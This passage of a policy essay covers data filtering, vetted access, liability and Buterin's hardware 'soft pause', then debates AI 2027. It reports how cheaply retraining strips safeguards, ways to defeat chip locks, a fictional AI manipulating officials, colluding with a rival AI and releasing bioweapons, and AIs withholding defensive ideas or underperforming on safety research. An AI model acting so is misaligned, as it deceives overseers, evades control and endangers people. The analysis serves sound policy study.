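The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues think those safeguards mostly hide knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model never acquired it.

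Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of a ten-thousand-step attack at about $50 and the cost of reversing the filter at under $100. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other predictions almost unchanged. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

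Both teams point out that the attacker also needs the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the contents were fairly harmless, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to collect. Filtering therefore offers some protection in biology, but much less in software security, where researchers routinely publish flaws and working attacks. *MiST* (2026) lists several projects that turned general models into security specialists by training them further on large collections of security text, and a criminal could copy the method.

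An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a forbidden subject, blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The team remarks that someone who can find the passage with a search tool can simply read it, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when the danger lies in knowing a fact, but it is weaker for hacking, because an agent that reads a public description of a flaw might go on to build the attack itself.

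Research also gives reason to expect better filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which made training on the removed subject about 7,000 times less efficient. They found that filtering works better as models grow, and Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models cost more to restore. K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so undoing a thorough filter on a model like that could cost much more.

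In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with periodic adjustments during the main stage of training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. This would be a serious obstacle if the text were scarce, but if computing were the only obstacle, a twentyfold increase would raise the cost from $50 to just $1,000.

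All four experiments dealt with the main stage of training, and none dealt with hacking. Moonshot's removal came later, after the model had been trained on an enormous amount of text, and K3.1 Pro may well retain much of what it learned about security from that text.

### What defenders lose

Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot's filter could hurt those organizations most. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, used open-weight models to defend itself.

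Security companies and well-organized criminal gangs can use further training to restore a skill that was left out of an open model. The volunteers who maintain an old program probably can't, and neither can a teenager who wants to break into it. Leaving the skill out therefore mostly limits amateurs, whether they are attacking or defending. That may be worthwhile where amateurs carry out many of the attacks, but they also do much of the defensive work in free software.

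### Giving the skill to approved users

The main alternative is vetted access, in which a developer keeps a dangerous capability on its own computers and offers it only to users it has approved. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, under a program called Glasswing. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

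OpenAI had announced the approach in December 2025, after its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* outlines the terms. "Qualifying users" would get trusted access, and the company would monitor its systems, block or reroute unsafe activity, and pay outside specialists to attack its safeguards. OpenAI was also testing Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for flaws and proposes repairs. Aardvark had already found new flaws in open-source projects.

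The larger benefit of vetted access is the time it gives defenders. According to The Decoder, the British institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 at least four months behind the closed models overall, and probably six. During those months, an approved defender can look for flaws with a better tool than an attacker who relies on open models. But the PHP flaws showed that a head start helps little when the fix can't reach everyone.

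On some tasks, vetted models may have already lost their lead over open ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95% on the CyberGym test, compared with 93% for a system listed as Daybreak Blue, which appears from its name to come from OpenAI's vetted program. One test is weak evidence, especially when both scores are near the maximum. But if anyone can download a model that matches the vetted one, vetting no longer keeps much capability from attackers.

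Some people conclude that closed developers should drop their precautions. Mowshowitz mocks this as reasoning that the genie is out of the bottle, so the only answer is to release a bigger genie. He is right that an open model doesn't make a stronger closed one harmless. Semafor's *AI is just software* makes a better case against restriction. It argues that nobody can stop software at a border, and that the way to prevent AI-driven hacking and bioterrorism is to harden defenses against them. Buterin would agree about the defenses, but he also wants more time to build them, and omission is one of the few ways to gain that time without checking who users are.

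One advantage of vetted access over open release is that a company can withdraw its approval if it has approved the wrong customer. The British institute calls the growing hacking skill of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But the same power lets a company exclude a competitor, or a government exclude people of a particular nationality. Vetted access also favors organizations that know how to apply. If a project with as few staff as PHP can't get access, it will have to depend on a large company that can, much as small websites depended on Cloudflare in October.

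Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model can also make it easier to rank users this way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without that knowledge and then let only trusted users connect it to a database that supplies what is missing. Rathi and Radford think a developer could efficiently train the removed material back into its own model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a third method, in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for approved users. Buterin praised filtering as a limit on uses, but in each case the filtered model becomes the lower tier of a system that ranks users. Moonshot's plan differed because the company promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights to everyone, but that promise doesn't commit it to doing the same with its next model.

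### Who decides what is missing

Whoever filters a model's training data also has power over its users. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event as easily as it can remove facts about weapons, and that a filter based on a trained classifier can remove a viewpoint. Filtering can also affect a model whose developers never chose it, if the model is trained on public text that someone else has already altered.

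Users may find such gaps hard to detect. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a company can publish a model's weights without its training data. People who download K3.1 Pro therefore have to rely on Moonshot's account of what it removed. The company made its choice while China was considering new export rules. A week before the announcement, the government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded in July, the hosts had discussed whether Beijing had any way to catch a model as strong as Mythos before a company released its weights. They imagined three futures: companies release what they like, China copies Anthropic's Glasswing, or the state takes over the laboratories.

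Open weights offer some protection against censorship, because people can train a model on whatever its developer left out. Historians would find this easier than bomb-makers would, since the texts they need are usually in libraries. But the protection depends on omissions being fairly easy to reverse. If methods like Glarou and Jaggi's make it harder for criminals to restore suppressed knowledge, they will also hinder historians.

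## Liability and a worldwide cut in computing power

A company that leaves hacking out of its model doesn't prevent other developers from including it. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin considered measures that would apply to everyone. He was responding to the criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling, which was AI safety advocates' argument that defenses may come too late. If AI matched humans within three years and became superintelligent three years later, as they thought likely, people would need to slow down dangerous work as well as build defenses. He admitted that in 2023 he had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

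Buterin worried that lawmakers tend to write rules that fit the technology of the moment. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, proposed requiring safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 had shifted much of the cost from training to use. He also worried that regulations usually exempt governments' own militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

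He therefore started with legal liability for harm done with AI. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to shut down most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

### Who pays for the damage

Liability lets the victims of harm sue whoever is responsible for it. A court doesn't need to know in advance which models are dangerous, so the rule doesn't go out of date as a cost threshold does. Much depends on whom the victims can sue:

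| Who pays | What they would have reason to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose AI that follows their instructions closely | Some are poor or anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Watch for dangerous uses and block them | People can run an open model without a deployer |
| Developers | Test models and build in safeguards | They lose control of an open model once they release it |
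| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | Secure their computers and laboratories | They are victims themselves |

Buterin thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives, because they decide what the AI does. A user who has to pay for accidents will want a tool that keeps responding to her, which Buterin compares to a "mecha suit" for the mind, and will avoid a system that pursues its own plans. He also expects fewer side effects than from holding companies liable. Liable companies may protect themselves by closing their models, checking identities or shutting out whole countries. This would create the ranking of users that he fears from vetted access.

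Users can't pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives them too little incentive to prevent one. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million of expected damage, so a user who had to pay in full would buy it. A user with only $100 million to lose would skip it, because it would reduce their expected loss by only $500,000. Buterin says people overstate this problem, since a typical customer has assets and developers would compete to sell AI that doesn't expose buyers to ruinous liability. But he accepts that somebody with enough money has to be responsible, and he considers deployers and developers reasonable targets for liability.

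For developers, Buterin suggests something like a tax on control. A developer may build things it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, it must use some of it for the public's purposes. This protects open models, but it also gives companies a bad incentive, because a company could reduce its legal risk by publishing a dangerous model and losing the power to withdraw it. Buterin replies that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway. That assumption was safer in January 2025 than it is now, because open models are only a few months behind closed ones in hacking.

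Buterin's most original suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment on the way to causing a catastrophe. Everyone who runs a server would then have a reason to secure it. But many small websites affected by the PHP flaws ran versions for which no patch existed, and under this rule their owners would have had to rewrite their sites, take them offline or pay a company like Cloudflare to protect them. Most would probably have paid, making more of the internet dependent on a few large firms.

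Liability would work well for the July attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had built the agents, was running them and had set their task. It is much less useful against an army, which a court may have no power over, or after a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin wrote that he would go for a soft pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. The pause would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. He would build the switch for it on that condition alone, but using the switch would also require warning signs that near-superintelligent AI had begun to do things that risked catastrophic damage.

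Registering hardware and verifying where it is might be enough to enforce such a cut. Buterin also describes a more advanced design:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, a short piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
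3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

The signatures would approve a week of operation without naming a particular device. Anybody could copy them to any machine, so the three bodies would have no practical way to let one machine run without letting them all run. The bodies might still try to sign in secret and give the signatures only to a favored army. To prevent this, Buterin would allow the hardware to demand a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. Engineers already use such proofs for simpler jobs. Virani's *Ethereum’s biggest gathering came to India for the first time* describes how the organizers of a conference in Mumbai confirmed that applicants for an Indian discount had a valid national identity document without seeing the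 document.

Buterin chose hardware because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of AI, especially early in each one. He thinks cutting that power by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it. But a weekly signature is slow for such a fight, since if the bodies sign on Monday and the emergency begins on Tuesday, the machines run for six more days.

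The cut would also wear off as researchers learned to do more with less. If better methods multiply what a given machine can do by *k* each year, and the cut divides computing power by *C*, the remaining machines catch up after

years = log *C* ÷ log *k*

| Yearly improvement in methods | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
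| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

A pause of one to two years is therefore plausible even if methods improve very quickly. They would probably improve more slowly than usual, because researchers need computers for their experiments. But the table only covers the remaining machines' combined capacity. A dangerous model already trained would still exist, and anyone with enough hardware outside the scheme could run it, though in fewer copies.

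### Targeted limit or temporary stasis

In an emergency, Buterin would go further than the best-known demand for precaution in 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter. His soft pause would switch off existing AI systems, which the letter would have left running, and it would last one to two years instead of six months.

The soft pause is narrow in other respects. It would be temporary, and it would not affect laptops, phones or any industry that doesn't run on large-scale AI. The switch would be little burden to developers unless someone used it. A pause would be far from stasis for technology as a whole, but it would come very close for AI, because the switch would cut computing power for programs that read X-rays as well as for rogue agents.

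A worldwide cut in computing power also fails to distinguish attackers from defenders, which is a serious problem for a position that calls for differential progress favoring defense. Buterin's plan for software security relies on AI to write proofs that programmers don't have time to write. He wants the pause partly so that software can be hardened, but it would take away the best tool for doing so and leave defenders with whatever AI runs on consumer machines. Exempting defenders would be difficult because armies would claim to be defenders too.

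The loss would be smaller in other fields. People can install air filters, stockpile masks and patch old websites without a large AI model, and the PHP episode suggests that installing fixes takes longer than finding flaws. Buterin claims that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true, but governments would have to be ready to work in that mode, and people who have just averted a disaster may feel they can relax.

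### Who holds the switch

Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that enforcing a pause would take something close to a world government. The soft pause is an attempt to do it with much less central power. The three bodies could stop everyone's machines, but they could not use the switch to read anyone's data, choose who may use AI or build a superintelligence of their own.

A uniform cut also preserves everyone's relative position, because it divides everybody's computing power by the same number. Buterin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead keeps widening. He therefore prefers equal limits for everyone and objects to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept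 limits.

His 2023 polls fit this preference, since the majority in each chose a ten-year delay for everyone over a monopoly. But someone would have to enforce that delay, and respondents who dislike an international monopoly on AI might dislike three international bodies with an off switch almost as much.

Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the machines and hard to keep them running. One advantage is that an army wanting to keep its machines running through an emergency would have to win over all three bodies. But the requirement creates another case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken or corrupt body could halt AI everywhere, or threaten to halt it to get something else.

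The machines could also be shut down by accident. If each body independently misses 0.1% of its weekly signings, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 14%. Daily signing would allow a faster shutdown in an emergency, but at the same rate of mistakes it would raise that chance to about 67%. Letting any two signatures keep the machines running would make accidents very rare, but two captured bodies could then overrule the third in a real emergency.

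Buterin doesn't say which bodies he has in mind. His design gives them about as little power as a worldwide off switch allows, and it is better than having a consortium run AI for everyone else. But the power is still centralized, and he can make it safer only by limiting what its holders can do.

### Building it and checking it

The lock would not affect hardware that companies already own. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, old chips stayed in use, and every new chip had a lock, a shutdown would reach half the stock after one year, 90% after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6. If superintelligence were five years away, manufacturers would have to start adding locks almost immediately, well before anyone had seen the warning signs.

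Owners would have the hardware in their own buildings and plenty of time to attack the lock. They might open the trusted chip or set back its clock so that an expired signature still works, so the chip would need a clock its owner can't change. Buterin suggests random inspections. An inspector could cut a machine off from new signatures and check whether it stops at the end of the week. Finding undeclared machines is harder, although a large data center is difficult to hide.

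Verifying location could help detect hardware moved in secret. One method times a chip's reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. This may show which part of the world the chip is in, but it doesn't show who is using it.

Buterin fears that AI may find shortcuts in cryptography, which could also let an AI forge the signatures and keep its own hardware running. Signatures built from hash functions would reduce that risk, but engineers would have to choose them before making the chips or find a safe way to update the locks on millions of chips later.

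Military machines are the hardest to check. Buterin likes a hardware lock because it makes exemptions difficult, unlike a law that orders people to shut down. But a government that can make its own chips could order some without the lock. During a 99% cut, its unlocked machines' share of the world's computing power would grow a hundredfold. Every other government would know this in advance, and Buterin says that when everyone else agrees not to advance, whoever cheats the most will get ahead. The switch therefore needs a treaty that lets foreigners inspect military data centers, which is a political problem that better cryptography won't solve.

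Accelerationists would also ask whether the limit would stay narrow. Buterin expects the nuisance of getting online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to consumer hardware. This is weak protection, since most phones and laptops are online all the time. He also estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does today in five years. If so, the scheme will either become useless or spread to laptops. He calls both liability and the switch stopgaps, which is reasonable as long as governments let them lapse.

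### Whether Buterin has changed his mind

In 2024, the abstract of *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* described Buterin as rejecting the view that people should slow or pause AI. The soft pause was therefore a change in his position, though a conditional one.

Buterin kept to the condition at first. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. Basu (2025) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin disagreed. He thought being able to cut computing power by 90 to 99% would be better than a complete halt, and he was concerned that limits aimed at large sites could hurt smaller, decentralized ones.

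On 3 November 2026, the day of Buterin's keynote at the Devcon conference in Mumbai, Dobler (2026) wrote in the German report *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that Buterin considered a brake on AI *aussichtslos*, or hopeless, and warned that without an alternative model AI safety would end in the dominance of a few. He seemed to have given up on slowing AI. The keynote's warning about security assumptions, which Faridi reported, is still a reason to want more time, whatever Buterin thinks of the chances of getting it.

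Five days later he made his view much clearer. American voters had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and a "yes" on 28 of them would restrict building. In a post on X that Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, describes, Buterin disagreed with the strong emotional reaction against the movement behind them and concluded that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". He gave three reasons, none of which depends on AI escaping human control:

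- The delay would be short, because better algorithms will let today's data centers do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two.
- The world needs the time to protect itself against hacking and biological threats.
- Many things besides AI hold science back, so slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less than a year.

These reasons support each other more than they may seem to. A delay of at most two years can do little harm and still be useful if defenders use the time well, and Buterin thinks they would. His third reason supports this, because vaccine trials and building work don't need to wait for better AI. Software verification gains less from the delay because it depends so much on AI, but slower construction, unlike the soft pause, would at least leave defenders the models they already have.

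The German summary is misleading if it suggests that Buterin opposes a brake. Its wording fits a prediction that nobody will manage to apply one, which he could believe while still wanting one. Since December 2025, he has become more supportive of a brake. He used to prefer an emergency switch to a halt on construction, but now he welcomes slower construction even before anyone declares an emergency.

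Local limits on building lack most of the features he wanted in 2025. They apply only in some places, so companies can build elsewhere. They would also slow the replacement of old chips. If the stock of chips grew by 40% a year instead of doubling, chips with the new locks would take almost seven years to make up 90% of it. But local limits should appeal to him in one respect, because each community decides only about its own land and no international body is needed.

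### Other calls to slow down in 2026

By then, heads of AI companies were also asking for a slower pace. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to thezvi, Amodei has since published a second part, which sets out a five-part plan for legislation and describes further steps Anthropic has taken alone.

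Pacing is more gradual than the soft pause, and it would let hospitals and defenders go on using AI. But regulating a pace requires measuring it. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text before the company trains it to be an assistant. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures or send in evaluators to check them. The soft pause stops everything, so it needs no such measurement once somebody has decided to use it.

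Some politicians want to go much further. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A permanent ban would need permanent enforcement, which Buterin was objecting to when he compared a pause to world government.

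Buterin has also objected to "Plan C". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes it as a plan for safety-minded laboratories to get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin argued that this could breed mistrust even among the laboratories that care about safety, and would leave a few of them deciding what happens to advanced AI. He would rather spread defensive capacity and access to open models more widely. He can accept a halt that binds everyone equally, but under Plan C the leading laboratories would be asking their rivals to stop while they held the lead.

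## Whether distributed defense could hold against a superintelligence

Spreading defenses widely makes sense only if they would work against a superintelligence. Buterin's most detailed argument that they could is his July 2025 reply to a widely read story in which AI wipes out humanity.

### How humanity loses in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI to do AI research. Its rivals start three to nine months behind. By early 2026 the AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50% faster, and by January 2027 it triples the speed. OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of that year.

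The story has two endings. In *AI 2027 is a scenario not a prediction*, Buteau summarizes the one where humanity loses. OpenBrain and the American government ignore warning signs because they fear that China will win. An AI called Agent-5 manipulates the top officials it advises and arranges a sham peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The AI that ends up in control, Consensus-1, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without causing symptoms. Once they have reached almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

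For this to happen, OpenBrain has to build an AI with the wrong goals and fail to notice. Leaders have to trust it with factories and robots, and the Chinese AI has to join it instead of opposing it. Nobody else can have AI good enough to stop the attack. Buterin mostly challenges this last condition. He also expects superhuman AI to arrive after 2027, and says his arguments become stronger the later it comes.

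### Biological attack

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario has the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

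Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so the three measures would only just stop it. He would also monitor the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which would make it much harder for a weapon to spread unnoticed.

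These figures are guesses, and the one for air looks generous. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year earlier, he had suggested that filtering might halve the spread or do somewhat better, and the Australian care-home trial found only 9% fewer infections. The result is quite sensitive to such changes:

| Starting from 18 infections per case | Infections per case with the defenses |
|---|---|
| All three measures work as Buterin estimates | 1 |
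| Better air only halves the spread | 2 |
| The disease escapes the tests for infected people | 3 |
| Both problems occur | 6 |

An intelligent attacker would try to cause the third case. Unlike a natural virus, a weapon can be designed around the tests people are known to use. Filters are harder to design around, although a weapon might spread through water or by touch instead. Buterin admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. He thinks an attacker couldn't win as suddenly with either of these as with the story's bioweapon.

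He hopes that an AI which already holds a powerful position would decide not to risk it in such a war, though he doesn't claim that humans would win. Suppose the AI values complete control at 1, a failed attack at 0, and its present position at *v*. Attacking makes sense only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. An AI that values its position at 0.9 wouldn't attack with an 85% chance of winning.

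Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that reality would probably be messier than his story, but he expects the AI to win a messy war too. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to a robot army built in America and China. Deterrence also requires a failed attack to have consequences for the AI. If people can't strike back or switch it off, it can try again.

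### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin's biological defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must be unable to talk people out of defending themselves. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time. Those odds might deter a cautious AI, but it could also spend years quietly weakening all three conditions before attacking.

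Buterin says the first condition depends on choices people make over the next few years. Governments could all rely on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or they could combine local systems with open-source ones. Lukas Finnveden, who discussed the essay with Kokotajlo, doubted that the AI systems of American police forces could resist those of the national military.

On hacking, Buterin supports his optimism about software with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code. An AI research tool compiled the figures for him, so the decline is weak evidence. He would also change how critical chips are made so that people can verify the hardware.

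Buterin also draws an argument from AI 2027 itself, which describes 100 million copies of a superintelligence thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't produce secure code, he says, superintelligence isn't nearly as powerful as the story assumes. This is a good reason to think that secure code is possible, but it doesn't mean people would get any, because in the story the copies work for the attacker.

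Events in 2026 support both sides. The PHP attacks showed how slowly fixes reach the people who need them, but thezvi reports that Google DeepMind formally proved key security properties of the messaging app Signal.

To counter persuasion, Buterin would give each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have an analyzer only slightly less capable than the persuader. A Taiwanese app already checks suspicious links and rumors on people's phones. He also wants a less uniform internet, so that a single source can't reach everyone. Getting such tools to everybody would be very hard in the time the story allows, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

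Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, asked those who hope defensive AI will stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. AI companies could have built such a tool. His example is evidence that people often fail to build defenses even when they can, which is a problem for d/acc at any level of AI capability.

### Attacks nobody has prepared for

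Showing that one bioweapon might fail doesn't show that humanity would survive. Abram Demski, another of Kokotajlo's commenters, argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. In response to Buterin's 2023 essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai had made the related argument that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single discovery favoring attackers could be enough to destroy humanity even if defenders succeed everywhere else. Rob Wiblin put this argument to Buterin on 80,000 Hours.

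Buterin answered that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he thought it wasn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. As with software, he thought the main challenge was the transition, before technology reaches a point where defense may be reasonably strong.

The cannon example is reassuring about conquest, because people who lose a castle can live to build something better, but much less so about a weapon that kills everyone. Still, an attacker's intelligence doesn't remove every physical limit. Any attack has to reach people's bodies, food, machines or beliefs, and general protections can block a method that nobody predicted. The objection is a reason to be less confident in any list of defenses, and a very good reason to keep the gap in intelligence from becoming enormous.

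Wiblin suggested distinguishing machines attacking machines from machines attacking humans, which explains why some gaps are worse than others. Defenders can change almost anything about their own software as soon as they learn of a flaw, but nobody can quickly rewrite human biology, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the immune system may be able to use it for years.

Buterin replied that machines should stand between people and whatever might harm them. Some cryptocurrency wallets already do this in a simple way, warning users who are about to send money to an unfamiliar address and simulating a transaction before the user approves it. He wants this protection to come from companies whose income depends on protecting users over the long term, since the maker of a website or app may profit from exploiting users. Wiblin accepted this for information but found it harder to apply to disease,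 though he thought clean air might be a general enough defense to help.

### Defenders who depend on AI

All these protections need capable AI that works for the defenders. Kokotajlo points out that in *AI 2027* nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people would have no loyal analyzer to expose Agent-5's lies. The Chinese AI wouldn't help either, because its developer, DeepCent, has been racing just as recklessly, and American leaders would be right to distrust that AI.

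Demski went further, arguing that the best AIs in the story, which are allies, would also design the defenses. They could fail to invent defenses that would stop the AIs themselves, or make bad versions of them. Another commenter imagined an AI that supplies filters against every virus except its own.

Tom Davidson, who was more sympathetic to Buterin, thought people might notice an AI withholding defensive ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, its developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many impressive d/acc projects and omit the few that mattered. Some employees would suspect it, but they probably couldn't convince the rest. He agreed that the situation would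 be different if the whole company supported d/acc and distrusted its AI.

In November 2026 thezvi reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This result doesn't show whether the AI lacks skill or is deliberately not trying, because the two could look the same from outside.

Formal verification is a partial solution, because a small program can check a proof even if a hostile AI wrote it. Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence would exploit flaws in the checker, or lead people to misunderstand what they had proved. That is possible, but a flaw should be much harder to hide in a small checker than in an entire operating system. The bigger limitation is that proofs apply to code and mathematics, so they cannot establish that a vaccine is safe or that an adviser is giving honest advice.

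This objection shows that d/acc is not enough on its own. An extra decade of building filters and sensors wouldn't help much if every AI able to run them were working for the attacker. People also need AI they can trust, or at least a reliable way to test it. Buterin supports that work in his reply, but it is separate from building defenses and could fail even if the defenses were excellent.

### Keeping up with the leader

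Buterin names the other condition himself. He writes that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". His policies therefore aim to prevent such a lead as well as to build defenses:

- **Slow down superintelligence.** He would prefer it in ten years rather than three, and in thirty rather than ten. A treaty on the most advanced hardware seems to him the least intrusive way.
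- **Spread capable AI.** He warns against general hostility to open models and supports publicly provided AI, though he doesn't want anyone to push the frontier forward merely because the result would be open.
- **Stop treating the race with China as a safety plan.** If an AI with no rivals goes wrong, nobody has the means to resist it.
- **Make laboratories more open about their work, and continue research on AI's goals.** He makes an exception for safety research that mainly makes AI more capable.
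- **"Armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves".** He rejects the universal surveillance often proposed for a "vulnerable world", partly because a powerful AI could take it over.

Kokotajlo agreed about open models and about the danger of relying on a single dominant AI, but he disagreed about relying on protecting potential victims. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, he said, because they can't put everyone in body armor. He thinks the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones aren't, and he wants countries to govern their development together.

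A six-month lead that would hardly matter in most industries could become decisive within months if AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* defines a research speed of *m* to mean that a company with AI makes *m* weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. A rival six months behind is then 6 × *m* months behind in ordinary research, which is a year and a half at three times normal speed and 25 years at fifty times.

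But the paper also says that such speeds wouldn't last. If research would reach its limits in five to ten years at the ordinary pace, it would reach them in about 18 to 37 days at a hundred times that pace. The leader would then slow down, and a rival with similar AI could catch up. The outcome depends on what the leader can do before then. Davidson thought a six-month lead might be manageable, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Kokotajlo thought it was probably too long, since the leader could use it to buy, absorb or ruin its rivals.

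He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, and by late 2026 the leading companies looked close. In November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, Google's scored 60 and OpenAI's scored 57, according to thezvi. These scores don't show how many months separate the companies, and they leave out unreleased models, which would matter most if AI began to speed up research dramatically. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario with a much closer race. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain's two strongest rivals start 2027 a month behind.

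Even a close race between several companies to build superintelligence could fail to protect people. Finnveden argued that if none of the superintelligences is loyal to people, they may overthrow humanity together and divide what they win. Davidson asked why they would all side with each other, since one could expose the rest in exchange for a reward, and humans can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was honest. Buterin's balance of power therefore needs at least one strong AI that sides with people, but Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to put a company more than three months behind.

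### Merging with the machines

Buterin's longer-term answer is to merge humans with machines, partly through brain-computer interfaces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that eye tracking and some brain scanning could come first. He wanted accelerationists to develop this technology as open source so that companies such as Microsoft or Huawei wouldn't control people's minds.

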